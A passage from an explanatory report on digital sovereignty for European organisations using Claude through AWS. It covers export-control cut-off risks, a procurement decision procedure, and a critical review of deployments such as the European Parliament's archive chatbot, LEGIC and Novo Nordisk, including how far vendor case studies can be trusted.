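AWS runs the machines in an AI Factory, and both AWS and Anthropic must obey US export law. If that law required them to stop access to Claude, they would have to stop it there too, even though the model is already in the building. How quickly they could do it, and whether they would need to reach the site, is unknown.

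### Austria's proposal

Austria drew the most ambitious conclusion. Alexander Pröll, its state secretary for digitalisation, asked EU countries to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union" and offered legal certainty, market access and capital. He made the request in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, which the Austrian government released on 28 June.

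The letter didn't explain how this could be done, and Pröll conceded that people would doubt it was possible. Pröll wrote that Europeans would otherwise remain "mere administrators of decisions made elsewhere". Anthropic didn't immediately reply to a request for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* (2026). Stanciuc reasonably called the request unusual in *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026). The controls ended two days later, which removed much of the urgency.

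A European office or data centre for Anthropic would not have changed the outcome. To escape such an order, the company that controls the model would have to be outside US jurisdiction, already hold the weights in Europe, and employ people there who could run and improve them. Even then, US export rules can still apply to American technology after it leaves the country. Anthropic has shareholders, staff, chips and more than a hundred billion dollars of contracts in the United States, so such a move is very unlikely. A smaller step, such as an EU company with a minority stake, would bring investment and perhaps influence but would not protect against an export order.

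### Models that a foreign government can't switch off

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone can download and run it. Once a hospital has a copy on its own machines, no order to the developer can remove it. An order could stop new versions, and sanctions could make replacement chips hard to buy, but neither would immediately interrupt the service.

European developers offer a different kind of protection. Mistral is a French company, so the US government has less direct power over it than over Anthropic. Mistral also publishes the weights of some of its models, and those models offer both kinds of protection.

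How much protection an organisation needs depends on how wide a cut-off it wants to survive:

| What a US order stops | What would still work |
|---|---|
| One or two Claude models, as in June | Another Claude model |
| All Claude models | Another developer's model on the same cloud |
| All American models | A European or open-weight model |
| American cloud services too | A European or open-weight model on a European cloud or the organisation's own machines |

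Only the event in the first row has happened. A shop that uses Claude for product descriptions can reasonably plan for that event alone, but an electricity grid operator has to consider the others too, because the one in the last row, even if unlikely, would do it serious harm.

The main drawback of this protection is that the available models are less capable. In late 2026 the best open-weight models were some months behind the strongest closed ones. They were also Chinese, so a buyer who insisted on a European model gave up more capability. A lag of a few months was significant because Anthropic replaced its Opus model several times that year. The gap matters most for difficult work, such as long programming tasks, and may not matter for sorting mail.

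An organisation can estimate how much extra work a weaker on-premises model would create. Suppose a benefits office drafts 1,000 letters a day, and a test on real cases shows that staff have to correct 5% of Claude's drafts and 12% of the open-weight model's. With the open-weight model, staff would correct 70 more letters a day, which at ten minutes each adds almost 12 hours of work. The office would also have to pay for the machines and engineers to run the model. If the test showed 5% and 6% instead, the office would have little reason to depend on an outside provider.

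Using both Claude and a local model is often a smaller compromise than choosing one. The office could use Claude for daily work and keep a smaller open-weight model ready on its own hardware, with prompts that staff have already tested. Quality would then be lower only during an outage. This meets the need for secure supply but not for independent operation, because Claude would still process the letters on ordinary days.

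### A decision procedure

1. Find the text of the requirement and the person who set it. "We need sovereignty" can't decide a purchase, whereas a clause that names a country, a SEAL level or the nationality of operators can. If nobody can produce a text, ask which of the questions in the first table worries them.

2. List the tasks separately. A regional health authority might have patient letters, staff training material and an emergency line, and it would be a waste to buy all three the protection that only one of them needs.

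3. If the task needs only a known location, use Bedrock in an EU Region or with EU routing. Most organisations should stop at this step. Amazon itself says that most customers can meet their requirements in its ordinary EU Regions.

4. If data may not leave the building but an American operator is acceptable, ask AWS for a quote for an AI Factory. Don't plan around it until AWS has confirmed in writing the country, the models, the staff and what leaves the site.

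5. If only people in the EU may operate the system but American ownership is acceptable, test the task on the models in the AWS European Sovereign Cloud. If they aren't good enough, ask about an AI Factory under that cloud's staff. If AWS can't offer one, this task can't use Claude yet.

6. If the requirement rules out American ownership or exposure to American court orders, choose a European provider or the organisation's own machines, with a European or open-weight model. Neither Amazon product meets this requirement.

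7. For every task, decide how long it could be without Claude. If the answer is weeks, a second Claude model is enough. If it is days, prepare another developer's model. If it is minutes, keep a model on machines that the organisation or a European provider controls, and switch Claude off for a day twice a year to see whether the replacement copes.

8. Before signing for several years, check AWS's model table for the Sovereign Cloud and the progress of the Cloud and AI Development Act. A public body that might have to meet level 2 or higher should insist on a right to end the contract early if its provider can't reach that level.

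## What European organisations have done with Claude on AWS

European organisations that use Claude on AWS have published much more about what they use it for than about where it runs. The European Parliament uses it to answer questions about its archive, and the Swiss company LEGIC uses it for programming and as a staff assistant. Published descriptions of these uses don't include the Region or routing option, and neither organisation appears to have reported any improvement since the April 2026 agreement.

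| Deployment | Data | Route | Where Claude runs | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Parliament archive | Public historical documents | Bedrock | Not published | 2024 |
| LEGIC | Company source code and internal documents | Bedrock | In or from one "chosen" Region, not named | Probably before April 2026 |
| European Parliament's staff tool | Speeches, amendments and other working texts | Outside the Parliament, provider not named | Not published | In testing in 2026 |

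### The European Parliament's archive

In October 2024 Anthropic announced "Ask the EP Archives", also called Archibot, a public tool that uses Claude on Bedrock to answer questions about the European Parliament's history. *An AI tool is making the European Parliament’s history easier to understand* (Davies, 2024) reported that the tool covered more than two million official documents dating back to 1952.

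Anthropic's *European Parliament expands access to their archives with Claude* puts the archive at 2.1 million documents and claims that the Claude-based tool cut the time for finding and analysing documents by 80%. The Parliament already had a public search page for its archive, and its *2023 annual report* counted 6,374 sessions on that page. With Claude, users can also ask questions in any of the EU's 24 official languages and get written answers with references.

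Ludovic Delépine, who runs the archive, explains the method in *Future-proofing archives in the digital age* (2025):

1. The software divides each document into overlapping passages of about 300 tokens and stores a numerical representation of each passage's meaning.
2. When someone asks a question, a keyword search finds the 10 best matches and a search by meaning finds the 20 best.
3. The software ranks these 30 results again and keeps no more than eight.
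4. Claude writes an answer from them, with the setting that controls variation in its wording at zero.

Basing answers on archive documents reduces the risk of hallucination, the tendency of AI models to make things up. Delépine says it avoids the problem, but Claude can still misread a passage, and it can't use a document that the search missed. If the eight results are single passages, Claude sees about 2,400 tokens of archive text, or a few pages. That is plenty for finding the date of a vote but very little for explaining how the Parliament's view of farm subsidies changed over 40 years.

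According to the *2024 Jahresbericht*, the annual report of the European Parliament's archive, staff found irregularities in 3% of the material they checked from the second and third parliamentary terms (1984 to 1994). Typical problems were contradictory dates and unreadable files.

Users asked 7,865 questions in ordinary language in 2024. The search page as a whole had 14,996 sessions, up 135% from 2023. The Parliament describes this as a 235% increase, but the total was 2.35 times the 2023 figure.

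EIPA's *Unlocking European Parliament cultural heritage archives*, an entry in a collection of public-sector projects, says the Parliament planned to judge the project by the number of searches. The Parliament has published no figures on accuracy or time saved, and Anthropic doesn't explain how the 80% was measured.

### The dispute over accuracy and data protection

Public knowledge of the Parliament's accuracy test comes from internal documents that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) obtained through a freedom of information request. ICCL's *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025) reports that the Parliament put 30 questions in French to Claude and to Titan, one of Amazon's own models. Claude gave the name of a first president as "Robert Schuman 7", which ICCL thinks is the address of a Brussels café. ICCL also objects that the Parliament didn't consider any tool that doesn't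 use a language model.

ICCL's account of the question is inconsistent, because it mentions both the first president of the Commission and the first president of the Parliament. The flyingpenguin blog post *Anthropic Claude is Confused About European Parliament History, But Who Isn’t?* quotes the question as being about the Parliament. If that is right, Schuman is a defensible answer, since he led the assembly from 1958, although Paul-Henri Spaak led its predecessor from 1952. The stray "7" is a mistake either way. The blogger asked several Claude models, got both names, and called ICCL's criticism overblown. But the blogger used Claude without the archive, so the experiment doesn't show how Archibot would answer.

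The test was also too small to show that the tool is reliable. Even if Claude had answered all 30 questions correctly, its true error rate could have been nearly 10%.

ICCL found that the Parliament hadn't carried out a data protection impact assessment. The internal documents rely instead on Anthropic's training methods and state that Claude models are "specifically trained to respect privacy". That is a poor substitute for checking which personal data the documents contain, who processes users' questions and how long anyone keeps them.

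The risk is fairly low, because the documents are already public. EU institutions follow their own version of the GDPR, which requires a formal assessment only for high-risk processing. The lack of one therefore isn't necessarily a breach. Still, old parliamentary papers can name private individuals, and a tool that gathers scattered mentions makes those people easier to find. The Parliament also expected researchers, archivists and historians to use the tool, but opened it to everyone.

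Delépine said in a promotional video for Anthropic that the Parliament had to stay in control of what it built. ICCL replies that Amazon is in control, because the Parliament uses the Commission's AWS contract and has no contract with Anthropic. Bedrock customers normally have no contract with Anthropic.

ICCL's point about control is stronger for the model itself. The European Parliament tested Sonnet 3 and 3.5, which AWS was due to retire on 30 July 2026. The Parliament still offered the tool on its archive website in August, presumably with a newer model, and the old test results are of little use for judging that model.

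The Parliament doesn't appear to have answered ICCL publicly. Delépine's article came out later in 2025 and doesn't mention the criticism.

Finn and Khosrowi raise a different concern in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’*, where they argue that such tools blur the line between finding documents and interpreting them. The Parliament invites people to "chat directly" with its documents, but Claude is interpreting a small selection of them. Finn and Khosrowi credit the tools with citing sources and sometimes pointing out bias. They doubt that disclaimers help much, because a user who doesn't know the subject may not notice an error. They want archives to describe the tools' intended use more carefully.

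Neither Anthropic nor the Parliament has said which Region the tool uses or how Bedrock routes its requests. Where the data is processed matters little for public documents, but journalists' questions about them could be more sensitive.

### LEGIC's coding tool and staff assistant

LEGIC makes contactless access systems, so the security of its customers' buildings depends partly on its source code. About 50 of its developers use Claude Code. Other employees use an assistant called Open WebUI to look up product specifications and troubleshooting instructions. *From Claude Code to Company-Wide AI*, the newest post on AWS's Swiss and Austrian blog as of June 2026, describes this work in detail.

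LEGIC chose Bedrock mainly because it already had AWS accounts with access rules, audit logs and organisation-wide limits. It wanted to add AI without another vendor review, which a direct contract with Anthropic would probably have required. It also pays only for what it uses, instead of buying a licence for each employee.

Another company could easily copy LEGIC's set-up. Each developer has a separate inference profile, so LEGIC can track each person's spending and control which models they may use. Service control policies restrict which models and Regions everyone can use. The staff assistant connects through a gateway that limits each team's usage and logs its requests.

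AWS says LEGIC kept its data "within its chosen AWS Region". That would be true of stored data under any of Bedrock's routing options, but LEGIC's prompts may have been processed elsewhere. If LEGIC chose Zurich and a current model, Bedrock could have processed them in the EU as well as in Switzerland.

LEGIC also required that no code leave its "trusted AWS environment". Bedrock runs Claude in accounts that belong to AWS, so the code leaves LEGIC's own accounts when Claude processes it. LEGIC relies on AWS's promise of zero operator access in those accounts.

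The savings are harder to accept as stated. AWS quotes someone identified only as Lukas, who says that $400 of tokens in one week saved more than a year of development time and a $100,000 annual licence. The team's fifty developers do roughly one person-year of work in a week, so if the claim is literally true, Claude saved about as much work as the whole team does in that time.

More likely, Claude Code helped build a replacement for the licensed software, and the year is an estimate of how long this would have taken by hand. If so, LEGIC saved the licence fee, minus the cost of maintaining the replacement. It saved the year of work only if it would otherwise have built the software itself.

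AWS also says LEGIC went from set-up to production in one week. That week can't include both Claude Code and the staff assistant, which came months later.

### A new tool for members of the European Parliament

The Parliament's second project involves much more sensitive text. The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI* reports that the Parliament was testing EPGenAI Hub in 2026 and could begin introducing it in September. About 2,100 people, a fifth of the staff, already used AI every day. Committee chairs had complained about members and assistants using AI to draft amendments, and some texts cited laws that don't exist.

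The Hub lets users choose a model based on how sensitive the task is. Models from Meta, OpenAI and Mistral run on the Parliament's own systems. ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet are also available but run elsewhere. The Next Web doesn't name the cloud provider or country that hosts Claude, so this may not be an AWS deployment.

The design sensibly matches where a model runs to how sensitive the data is. Its weak point is that users choose the model. A parliamentary assistant in a hurry could paste a confidential draft into a model outside the Parliament, unless the software blocks it.

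Claude's place in the Hub isn't secure either. The Parliament's press service said the selection was under review and that European models were becoming available through the cloud providers the Commission had recently hired.

### Two customers whose processing location is unknown

Anthropic also names Novo Nordisk and Norges Bank Investment Management on its compliance page, but neither is useful evidence of European processing.

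Anthropic says Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, "handles $1.7T in assets with European data protection compliance". The $1.7T is the size of the fund, not a result of using Claude. Anthropic doesn't say how the fund buys Claude or where Claude runs.

Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company, had built 2,500 chatbots on Bedrock by 2025, according to AWS's *Novo Nordisk Scales to 2,500+ Use Cases with Secure Generative AI* (2025). A separate system, NovoScribe, uses Claude to draft clinical study reports, and Anthropic's *Novo Nordisk accelerates clinical documentation and drug development with Claude* says regulators have responded well to it. Where NovoScribe processes data isn't public.

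The time savings reported for Novo Nordisk also differ. Anthropic says Novo Nordisk cut the time it spends on regulatory documents by 90%. Drug Discovery and Development reports that the time for a clinical study report fell from 12 weeks to 10 minutes, a cut of more than 99.9%. Both could be right if the 10 minutes covers only Claude's draft and the 90% includes human review. A company using either figure to plan staffing would need to know whether it includes that review.

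### Before and after April 2026

The archive tool and Novo Nordisk's chatbots are older than the April agreement, so it can't have made them possible. LEGIC's Claude Code set-up is probably older too, since it came some months before the staff assistant, which already existed when AWS described the set-up in June. New capacity could still have made any of these services faster or more reliable, but none of the customers appears to have reported that.

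Novo Nordisk expanded its work with AWS after April. BioPharm International (2026) reported on 10 August that Novo Nordisk had made AWS its preferred cloud provider and that the two companies had opened a research hub in London. This new commercial partnership is not evidence of more European capacity for Claude.

The company that confined Claude Code to London comes closest to showing a visible change, because in March AWS hadn't listed single-Region processing there for Opus 4.6. But AWS didn't connect that option to the agreement.

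### How far to trust a vendor's case study

Amazon and Anthropic choose which customers to write about, and they have little reason to choose one whose project failed, so five success stories don't show how many other projects failed. Some reports also describe planned installations as working ones, as one did with Akbank.

Savings figures usually come from people with an interest in the result. The supplier wants to sell more, and the manager who approved the project wants it to look worthwhile. Their figures can still be accurate, but these interests affect what they choose to count.

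Anthropic's figure for the Parliament may or may not include the time spent checking Claude's references. If an archivist who used to spend 10 minutes finding an answer now spends two, the saving is 80%. If the archivist then needs five minutes to check the references, the job takes seven minutes and the saving is 30%.

None of these accounts includes a comparison group, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from Claude and how much from better-organised documents or a new search engine. The Parliament could test this by giving the same questions to two groups of researchers, one with Claude and one with only the search page, and having archivists mark the answers without knowing which group wrote them.

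The technical descriptions are more dependable than the reported savings because a reader can test them by building the same thing. A buyer offered a reference customer should ask which source Region, inference profile and model version that customer used, and how its staff did the same job before. The published stories leave out these details.
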